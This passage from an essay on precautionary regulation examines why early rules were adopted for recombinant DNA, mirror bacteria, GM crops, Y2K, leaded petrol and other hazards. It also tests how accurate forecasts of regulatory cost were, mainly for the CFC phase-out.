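Few laboratories met the strictest standards. In spring 1977, nearly a year after the guidelines came out, Time's *Doomsday* reported that two new P4 facilities were almost ready, one in a trailer behind barbed wire at NIH and the other in former germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Universities were building P3 laboratories, which cost less. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert worked in the P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a year while Harvard finished its own. His group got bacteria to make a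 form of rat insulin there.

Gilbert needed a P4 laboratory for his work on human insulin. He flew to England with a group of students and young researchers and "a laboratory in a kit", as he recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. They worked for a month at Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment, where they changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that the experiment failed because of a contaminated tube. A rival team at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre in California built the human insulin gene from laboratory chemicals. This replaced the risky step, so the team didn't need a P4 laboratory, and it announced its success in September 1978.

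The weakened strains also took time to develop. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama and a member of the NIH committee, developed the best known, χ1776. His patent, *Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same*, traces to an application filed in September 1976, 19 months after Asilomar. By January 1977 NIH had certified χ1776 with either of two plasmids, along with one modified virus, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. A researcher whose experiment required EK2 could therefore have waited almost two years for a permitted host, even with a suitable laboratory.

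The usual estimate of the total delay comes from LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University. Walters wrote in December 2000, in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, that Asilomar and the NIH committee probably set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". He had served three terms on that committee and admired its work, so he had some reason to make the delay look short. But James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and one of the rules' fiercest opponents, also remembered "a couple of year delay", in an interview that Grace quotes. Their agreement is reassuring, but neither of them measured the delay.

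Even if they are right, a two-year delay could have cost very little or a great deal. Suppose a technology will eventually be worth $100 billion a year, starting 25 years after the first experiments. If a two-year setback postpones everything that follows, people lose $200 billion of benefits, worth about $58 billion at the time of the setback when discounted at 5% a year. If later researchers catch up, the loss is close to zero. Future patients would have borne most of any such loss. Like the people an anticipatory rule would save, they didn't know they would be affected and couldn't lobby. Diabetics probably lost little, because they could use insulin from pigs and cattle.

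### Why scientists accepted the cost

The researchers who wrote the rules also bore the visible burden of following them. Berg chose the guests at Asilomar, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier. Compliance with the moratorium was complete even though no funder was enforcing it, which supports his suspicion.

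Funders had a strong hold over researchers. Although the containment guidelines were not law, federal agencies could require the people they funded to obey them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to treat two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH penalised his existing grants and, for three years, made it harder for him to win new ones.

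There was also little industry to object in 1975. Companies never had to follow the guidelines, but they did, and Grace reports that they were more careful than most universities because they had more money to spend on safety. Berg believes that the prospect of profit later made people lose interest in banning the research.

Scientists also feared that other people would write the rules if they didn't. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their work. The organisers sat up that night drafting a statement. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) shows that the threat of outside regulation was real. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, although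 none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board, which included a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

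Whether the guidelines count as a cheap precaution depends on the starting point, as Gustavsson pointed out about taxes. Compared with having no rules, they took researchers' time and money, but they may have been less of a burden than an act of Congress, which only Congress could have relaxed. A scientist could therefore have supported the guidelines to avoid legislation, without worrying much about germs.

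The rules may also have been too lenient, because the researchers wrote them for themselves. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter during the conference saying that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

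### Watson, Cohen and Lederberg

When Berg called for a final show of hands, four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Watson and Cohen had signed the letter that started the moratorium.

At Asilomar, Watson called for the pause to end without the detailed restrictions that one of the working groups proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked what had changed in the past six months. Watson had been more cautious at a meeting in January 1973, when a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth it for progress against cancer. Watson replied that he couldn't accept this so easily, since the dead might have nothing to do with the research.

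Lederberg, a geneticist who had discovered that bacteria can mate, feared that the recommendations would become law. Cohen, a co-inventor of the standard method for joining DNA, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. He later described the conference as "a sort of witch hunt" in which scientists were afraid to disagree. If he was right, scientists were less willing to accept the burdens of precaution than the show of hands suggested. But Watson and Cohen objected openly, and nobody punished them for it.

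Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who also voted no, wondered how anyone could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. Fredrickson later agreed that the rules had "paradoxically hobbled" the study of the risks. A strict rule can therefore do harm partly by slowing the research that would justify relaxing it.

### How the rules loosened

The Asilomar statement called for protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as scientists learned more. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

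NIH took another 18 months to act on this. It published draft revisions in September 1977 and held a hearing that December. In July 1978 it published a new proposal, 136 pages long with its supporting documents, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and held another hearing. Fredrickson issued the revised guidelines on 22 December 1978. They put most experiments in lower containment levels and exempted some completely. He estimated that he had spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978.

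Walters thought the lack of a clear procedure for changing the 1976 rules may have been a bigger problem than the rules themselves. Without one, any proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them. Members of Congress were also considering a new regulator, and Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary who oversaw NIH, was taking a close interest. By the start of 1979, even Singer, an early advocate of caution, complained that the committee was becoming "ponderous".

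The 1978 revision let anyone propose a change to the guidelines. NIH would publish the proposal for comment at least 30 days before a meeting, and the committee would vote on it in public. After that, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. By about 1982 most oversight had passed to the universities' own safety committees.

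Hammond (2020) reports in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that the NIH committee went on to review gene therapy and that NIH replaced it only in December 2019.

### Cheap from the start, or made cheap?

The moratorium supports the idea that people accept early precautions when they require little sacrifice. It was short, and the scientists who proposed it had kept it narrow so that others would agree. But the sacrifice required by the guidelines was not obviously small when scientists accepted them. Watson recalled that after Asilomar he could not tell whether he faced a delay of six months or several years.

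Scientists did have a promise that the rules would change, and such a promise can greatly lower the expected cost. Suppose a rule costs a field $10 million a year for 30 years, $300 million in all. If there is a 90% chance that three years of research will show the danger to be imaginary, and officials then drop the rule, the expected cost is 0.9 × $30 million + 0.1 × $300 million, or $57 million. The promise would therefore make the rule much less objectionable to people who thought the danger was probably imaginary, and those most confident that the research was safe would gain the most from a good review procedure.

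The timing fits this explanation. By mid-1977 the evidence on K-12 was reassuring, but the rules stayed burdensome until NIH had a workable way to change them, and then the burden fell quickly. The weakened strains probably contributed less to this drop. They reached laboratories only a few months before experts at the Falmouth meeting concluded that ordinary K-12 was safe as well, and Grace reports that the weakened strains were less feeble than their makers had believed.

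The burden of the rules was also light by luck, because the danger turned out to be negligible. The rules became less burdensome because the scientists bound by them wanted them relaxed and the evidence supported relaxing them. Nobody knows what would have happened if the evidence had been alarming. Grace doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on a mere suspicion of moderate danger, since they wanted to continue and disliked outside control. They did give up a little research for a while, but that is much weaker evidence of whether they could have borne a large and lasting burden.

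NIH could also rely on containment because nearly all the early experiments took place indoors. It banned the release of recombinant organisms when few people were ready to release any. In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and one of their themes was biotechnology that conventional containment cannot cover. A weakened host cannot replace an organism that has to survive in a field or a river to be useful. Participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which some biologists think nobody should make even in a P4 laboratory.

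## Are there costly early rules, or cheap precautions that nobody required?

Ozone, the lunar quarantine and genetic engineering became standard examples because people made rules early, so they are a poor guide to why early rules happen.

Suppose people suspected 100 hazards before anyone had proved them, 80 of them cheap to guard against and 20 expensive, and governments made early rules for a tenth of each group. A historian who studied only the ten early rules would find that eight required cheap precautions, and might conclude that low cost had been decisive, though it had made no difference. Now suppose the 100 hazards were split evenly between cheap and expensive, and governments made the same ten rules. Hazards that were cheap to guard against would then have received early rules four times as often as expensive ones, 16% against 4%. Because the ten rules are the same in both cases,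 the historian could tell the cases apart only by also counting the hazards that got no rule.

Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. A fairer comparison needs expensive early rules, as well as cheap precautions that nobody required.

### Sorting a dozen cases

The table sorts twelve cases by the cost of the precaution and by whether people acted before the harm had happened or been proved. Cost counts as low if people could get most of what they wanted in another way, or if the activity they gave up had barely begun. It counts as high if they still stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. Low and high refer to the cost at the time of the decision to everyone who bore it, not just the party that complained most.

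| | Early rule or action | No early rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | US ban on CFC sprays (1978); Apollo quarantine; recombinant DNA rules; US ban on civil supersonic flight over land (1973); Antarctic mining ban (1991); ban on blinding lasers (1995); campaign against mirror bacteria (since 2024) | Leaded petrol (1925); lifeboats on large liners (before 1912) |
| **High cost** | Year 2000 computer repairs; European limits on genetically modified crops | Limits on greenhouse gases (1980s) |

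Four of these are familiar from the ozone, Apollo, genetic engineering and Kyoto cases. Apollo counts as cheap only for the precautions NASA accepted, and the recombinant DNA rules count as cheap only if the delay they caused was as short as their supporters remember. Greenhouse gases are in the bottom right because scientists were warning about them by the end of the 1970s, and cutting them would have affected nearly every industry.

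### Bans on things that hardly existed

In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not used such weapons in battle on any scale, but American contractors had built prototypes and a Chinese state company was advertising one for export. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban, found no comparable case more recent than an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets.

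Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. They also kept the lasers they valued most. The protocol allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

The 1973 American ban on civil supersonic flight over land was cheap for a different reason. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so the ban was likely to hurt only Concorde, which Britain and France were building and which had not yet carried paying passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the flights because surveys showed that people found them too noisy, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026). In 1964 the agency had Air Force jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and 27% of the residents surveyed said they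 could not learn to live with them. Because the tests had already shown that booms annoyed people, the ban was early only in that it came before regular civil supersonic flights.

The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight became more expensive as the technology improved. Because the agency had banned a speed and not a level of noise, an airline gained nothing from a quieter supersonic aircraft. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. By then NASA was testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump", according to Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*. A White House order requires final standards by mid-2027, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*. NASA built its aircraft partly to give regulators evidence for changing the rule, so the ban prompted some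 invention, but only after half a century.

In 1988, governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under certain conditions, but Australia and France refused to sign. In October 1991, the Antarctic Treaty's members banned all mining there. Nobody was mining in Antarctica at the time, and nobody had found a deposit worth digging through the ice for. The United States still worried about what it might be giving up, and it insisted on a way out. From 2048, any full member can call for a review, and a country can leave if the members adopt a change that fails to take effect within three years. This exit probably helped in the same way as the promise to review the recombinant DNA rules.

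All three bans covered something that had hardly begun. Collingridge expected control to be cheap at that stage, so the bans are weak evidence that governments acted because the cost was low.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss such a bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might miss it too, and most antibiotics would fail against it.

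In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had themselves worked towards making it before deciding against it.

Giving up mirror life would sacrifice little because a substitute exists for its main use. Mirror versions of single molecules are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria could produce them. But chemists can already make such molecules without living cells, and better methods could supply enough for medicine, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The Public Health Agency of Canada expects no benefits from mirror organisms.

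As of late 2026, nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might need 10 to 30 years to do so. No research group is known to be trying, though the EU, the United States and China all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The scientists' restraint is hard to interpret because they are obeying a request not to do something they can't yet do.

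The firmest rule so far is American. On 20 July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, among other experiments. A laboratory that breaks the policy can lose its grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. But the policy is a condition of funding, as the NIH guidelines were in 1976. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy does not ban privately funded work; a ban would take an act of Congress.

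There is no treaty on mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed by regulation. The international *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* it convened was still preparing its recommendations in mid-2026.

People mostly agree that a living mirror cell should not be made, but they disagree about which steps towards it to forbid. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. According to the WHO, some scientists want to draw the line there. Others are wary of forbidding too much. At a debate reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva science foundation, argued for narrow red lines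 instead of sweeping rules. Agreement therefore weakens as the forbidden research becomes more useful.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* compares the warning about mirror life with the 1970s pause on recombinant DNA. Those biologists gave up more, because they postponed experiments they could have done the following week.

### The computer bug that everyone paid to fix

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so that 2000 looked the same as 1900. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s finding and repairing them. The consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, or 1–2% of a year's world output. The US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States, spread over several years. The repairs cost far more than the Apollo quarantine, and they were made before anyone had seen the disaster they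 were meant to prevent.

Several things made it possible. The date could not move, so waiting had no benefit past the last point at which repairs could still be finished in time. In Apollo, by contrast, the deadline was part of the project and discouraged precaution. Engineers could also easily demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, so only the scale of the damage was in doubt. And a bank that repaired its systems was mainly protecting itself from breakdowns and customers' lawsuits.

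Governments added pressure. American bank regulators set deadlines for Y2K testing, and Congress limited Y2K lawsuits in 1999, partly because companies feared them. But most of the money came from organisations acting in their own interest, so this was early action more than an early rule. Some of the money also went to replacing old equipment that companies would soon have scrapped anyway.

Whether they overspent is still disputed. Countries that did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, had few serious failures. But these countries also depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made.

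### Europe and genetically modified crops

European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops are a better test, because the rule was binding and the harm was unproven. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. Several governments had said they would block approvals until labelling and tracing rules were stricter. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade law. Since 2015 member countries have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops, and most have done so in all or part of their territory.

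Agricultural economists at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that the restrictions cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year in lost income. American officials complained that the United States was losing about $300 million a year in maize exports. The European farmers' loss was well under half of one per cent of the value of EU farm output, and they could keep planting the seed they already used. The case is in the high-cost row because the total was large, but someone who gave more weight to the substitute could reasonably move it.

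European politics favoured restrictions on GM crops. The best-known seed company, Monsanto, was American, and so were many of the farmers who lost sales. European shoppers saw no benefit to themselves, because the first crops mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects. They had also recently learned that British officials had been wrong to reassure them about beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease. But European companies bore some of the cost too. Novartis, Zeneca and others had invested in GM crops, and they failed to stop the restrictions.

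The limits were much looser where strict ones would have hurt Europeans more. European livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it genetically modified, and could not easily have replaced it. The Union kept approving GM crops for import as animal feed while its members refused to grow them.

### Leaded petrol and the Titanic's lifeboats

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from exploding too early in an engine, a fault called knocking. The fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 lead poisoning drove five workers at a New Jersey refinery mad and killed them, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales.

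The harm to workers was no longer in doubt, but it was unclear whether breathing small amounts of lead from exhaust would hurt the public too. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned that it might. An expert committee then spent a few months examining 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but said that wider use might bring new hazards and that the government should keep studying them. The government didn't, and for about 40 years most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory.

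Midgley had tested ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and knew that it prevented knocking. It cost more than petrol, and far more of it was needed than lead, perhaps a tenth of the fuel or more. If ethanol cost ten cents a gallon more than petrol, a 10% blend would cost one cent a gallon extra. Motorists were already paying about three cents extra for lead. So the precaution looks cheap for motorists, although distillers would have struggled to supply the whole country and historians disagree about how practical ethanol was.

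Replacing the lead additive with ethanol would have been expensive for the companies. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly owned the business that sold the additive and held patents on it, while nobody could own ethanol. DuPont was in the opposite position on CFCs in 1986, when the substitute was more profitable. The Surgeon General could only make recommendations, because no federal agency had the power to ban a fuel additive. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

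The main obstacle to adequate lifeboats was an old rule. British regulations from 1894 set the number of boats by the size of the ship, but the number stopped rising at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* was over 46,000 tons. It legally needed 16 boats and carried 20, with room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. About 1,500 of them died when it sank in April 1912.

More lifeboats would have been a trivial expense on such a ship, though they would have taken up deck space that first-class passengers enjoyed. The designers had already fitted lifting gear that could have handled several times as many. But the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, thought the Atlantic crossing was safe and left its lifeboat scale unchanged. The sinking of the liner *Republic* after a collision in 1909 seemed to support this view, because other ships arrived in time and its boats ferried nearly everyone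 across. Officials came to see lifeboats as ferries to a rescue ship, so they saw no need for a seat for everyone. Shipowners also sat on the committee that advised the Board on changing the scale.

More lifeboats might not have saved everyone on the *Titanic*. The crew struggled to launch the boats they had before the ship sank, and more than 400 places went unused. Extra boats can also make a ship less stable. In 1915 the *Eastland*, an already unstable steamer that had just taken on more lifeboats and rafts, rolled over in Chicago, and 844 people died.

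Owners with a profitable product blocked one precaution, and officials neglected the other, believing the danger had passed. Nobody refused either one because the country couldn't afford it. Low cost removes one objection to a precaution, but someone still needs a reason to adopt it and the power to do so.

### Lists of technologies that people held back

Two surveys have collected cases on purpose. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looks for people who had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what they gave up in the three cases it has investigated:

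| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests that grew into national movements; accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

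These sums are far larger than any in the ozone or Apollo cases, but they don't clearly refute the idea that early precaution must be cheap. Much of the nuclear restraint followed accidents, and the ethics boards grew out of scandals over earlier experiments on people. Geoengineering is the only clear case of people holding back before the harm, and they did so mostly through disapproval rather than binding rules.

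It is also unclear who was tempted. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance. Cooling the planet might benefit the world by trillions of dollars, but no company could charge the world for it. Korzekwa can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This fits Wilson's point about thinly spread benefits.

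Korzekwa adds a reason why costly restraint can last. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so the people making the decision don't feel the loss of the forgone benefit. Restraint can also keep a technology expensive, which makes giving it up seem less costly later. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build until about 1970, when regulation and protest cut the number of new ones and engineers lost the practice that would have lowered the cost further. A country that gives up nuclear power today is giving up an expensive product, partly because of that earlier restraint.

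Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has a broader list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. Maas says that many still need much more analysis. The essay that introduced the project, Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that observers had thought many of these technologies inevitable. They include a ten-gigaton bomb, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered.

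There were probably more cases than anyone has found, because technologies that were never built leave few records. But many of the known cases have little to do with safety. Governments dropped nuclear aircraft partly because they were expensive and not very useful, so caution saved money. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s, and weak batteries are a simpler explanation than a decision to hold back.

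The two lists have the same flaw as the standard examples, since they include a case only if somebody held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* states this in its aim. It searches for expensive restraint, while people who write about ozone and Moon rocks tend to find cheap restraint. Neither approach shows how often a suspected hazard got an early rule.

### Three claims and twelve cases

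The claim that early rules arise only where precaution is cheap looks wrong if "cheap" refers to total cost. Europe's limits on GM crops were binding, came before any proof of harm and cost hundreds of millions of euros a year. A defender could reply that the loss was small relative to European farming as a whole, or that much of it fell on foreigners. Both replies are reasonable, but they change the meaning of "cheap" after the result is known. The Year 2000 repairs are much weaker evidence against the claim, because most of those who paid were protecting themselves.

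The table gives almost no support to the claim that early rules are more likely when precautions are cheap. Rules came early for seven of the nine cheap precautions (78%) and two of the three expensive ones (67%). Randomly shuffling the "low cost" and "high cost" labels among the twelve cases would put the cheap ones at least this far ahead about 62% of the time. Moving GM crops to the cheap row would change the figures to eight of ten and one of two. Adding ten forgotten cases like the lifeboats would cut the share of cheap precautions with early rules from 78% to 37%, well below the share for expensive ones. Such cases are easy to imagine, because any safety device that became compulsory after an accident might be one.

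The stringency claim does best, because it can be tested inside a single case, as with Apollo.

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets continue | Is the part that continues less dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Weapons designed to blind | Lasers for aiming and measuring, which can blind by accident | Partly |
| Supersonic flight | Civil flights over US land | Military flights | No, the boom is the same |
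| European GM crops | Most growing of GM crops | Imports for animal feed | Probably, since the crops are not growing in European fields |
| Mirror organisms | Federal funding to create them | Private work, and research on single mirror molecules | Private work no, single molecules yes |

Officials usually stopped adding precautions when going further would have meant giving up something they valued. In the supersonic case, the difference in danger can't explain where they set the limit. Private work on mirror organisms is an exception, because the government left it alone for lack of legal power, not because stopping it would be expensive.

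Twelve hand-picked cases can show that something happens, but not how often. These are mostly American and European, and anyone who classifies them already knows how each one ended. To measure frequency, a researcher would have to start with warnings instead of rules, for example by listing every new hazard that scientists raised in a leading journal over several decades. One person would then estimate the cost of precaution from documents written before the decision, without knowing what was decided, and another would record whether a rule followed.

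## How accurate are cost estimates made before a rule takes effect?

Governments decide on a precaution before anyone knows what it will cost, so they rely on forecasts. If those forecasts tend to be too high, governments may have rejected early rules because cheap precautions looked expensive. CFCs are a good test case because economists and lobbyists made cost estimates for the same few chemicals for about twenty years.

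### What people expected the CFC rules to cost

The $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs that DuPont warned about in 1975 measured the size of the industries connected with CFCs. A rule would have cost that much only if all those industries had closed and their workers had found no other work.

Later forecasters estimated the cost of particular rules. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated for RAND, an American research institute, that freezing US production at its 1980 level would cost $275–342 million over the decade. They treated the money that CFC users would lose to other Americans through higher prices as a separate item, because it isn't a loss to the country as a whole. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated that a complete phase-out would cost the United States about $2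 billion a year, assuming that substitutes would cost two or three times as much as CFCs.

The highest estimate came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In *The High Cost of Cool*, Lieberman (1994) forecast that replacing CFCs in cooling equipment alone would cost Americans $44.5–99.4 billion over ten years. Averaged per year, that is at least twice the National Academies' estimate for all uses of CFCs.

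Car air conditioners made up $28–42 billion of the total. Lieberman assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more repairs or refills, and that each repair or refill would cost $100–150 more than before. Another $0–32.1 billion was for extra electricity, in case the new equipment was less efficient. Studies by the EPA and the Department of Energy had found little or no loss of efficiency, so almost a third of the highest total depended on a disputed assumption.

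But Lieberman was right that prices had jumped. The common CFCs had sold for less than $1 a pound wholesale, and by 1994 they cost $8–10. Part of that rise was a tax, so some of the extra money drivers paid went to the government. In a later paper, *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman maintained that the treaty's costs had been substantial and still were.

### Checking the forecasts against prices

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared two sets of forecasts with what happened. RAND published the first in May 1986, 16 months before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the EPA published the second in August 1988. Hammitt had himself estimated CFC costs at RAND with Camm, Quinn and colleagues (1986), in *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions*.

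The method relies on the US government's permits, which limited the supply of CFCs. As the limit tightened, the price rose until enough users gave up CFCs. If a kilogram used to cost $2 and now costs $7, users who still buy it have no cheaper alternative, and the last users to quit switched to one that costs about $7. The extra $5 is therefore roughly the added cost of replacing the last kilogram.

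| Chemical | Main use | RAND's 1986 cost forecast | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Foam | Much too high | New chemicals, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b |
| CFC-12 | Cooling | Much too high | A new chemical, HFC-134a |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | Slightly too low | Other solvents, and processes that needed less |

Americans cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 40–60% from the forecast level at prices of only $6–8 a kilogram. RAND's forecast was wrong where companies developed new molecules. In 1986 nobody could make HFC-134a commercially. In March 1988, companies said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. But from 1991 until at least 1997, most new American car air conditioners used HFC-134a.

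The result for CFC-113 is surprising because electronics companies found it fairly easy to stop cleaning circuit boards with it. But Hammitt's method measures the cost of replacing the last kilogram, which can be high even when most of the rest was cheap to replace.

The EPA's August 1988 forecast was too low. It put the treaty's cost at $21 billion if companies adapted quickly and $40 billion if they adapted slowly, and only the slow case came close to the prices of 1990 and 1991. Hammitt attributes this partly to governments' later decision to speed up the phase-out, which made companies switch before cheap substitutes were ready. A more accurate forecast wouldn't have changed the American decision, because even at $40 billion the treaty would have returned nearly $90 for each dollar spent.

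### Twenty-five rules

CFCs could be unusual. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for every environmental or workplace safety rule with both a regulator's cost forecast and a detailed later estimate. They found 25, and counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later estimate.

| What regulators forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
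|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution cut | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of pollution cut | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

According to the paper's summary, 12 forecasts of total cost were too high and 6 were too low. Its detailed results show that the 6 underestimates were of cost per unit, and that regulators underestimated total cost for only two rules, both small.

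According to Harrington and colleagues, total costs were often lower than forecast because rules achieved less than expected. American officials expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to make coke ovens safer for workers, but the companies spent $5–7 million, largely because they didn't fully comply. The EPA and the workplace safety agency overestimated the cost per unit for six rules and underestimated it for six. But regulators overestimated it for seven of the eight rules that used tradable permits or charges, which let companies find their own cheapest method.

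### Does a high forecast prove bias?

Supporters of regulation often say that forecasts greatly overstate its cost. Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian think tank, wrote that estimates for environmental rules are often at least double the actual cost, and sometimes ten or more times as high. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a paper from the EPA's economics centre, explained why overestimates of this size don't prove that forecasters are biased.

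Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. The best forecast is $100 million, which is right on average. Half the time it will be twice the actual cost, and otherwise two-thirds of it. Across many such rules, the ratio of forecast to actual cost would therefore average about 1.33, and forecasters would seem to exaggerate by a third even though they had made no systematic error.

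Counting how often forecasts are too high can mislead in a similar way. If nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, the average is $100 million. A forecaster who always predicts $100 million is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Real rules sometimes have unexpectedly high costs too. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it expected the ban to cost $135 million in all. But the substitutes worked poorly on potatoes, and the spread of one plant virus alone may have cost growers more than $100 million.

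Simpson proposed a better test: plot actual costs against forecasts and check whether the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. For the 18 rules with usable figures, the slope was 0.95, and chance could explain the difference from 1. This is weak evidence that forecasters are unbiased, because the sample is small and eight of the rules came from a single Dutch plan.

The size of the errors matters more. The forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times it. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if that chance is above 0.4%. If the $2 billion is a forecast that could be wrong by as much as these were, the true cost could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $10 billion, and the break-even chance anywhere from 0.04% to 2%. Uncertainty about cost can therefore be as big a problem as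 uncertainty about the danger.

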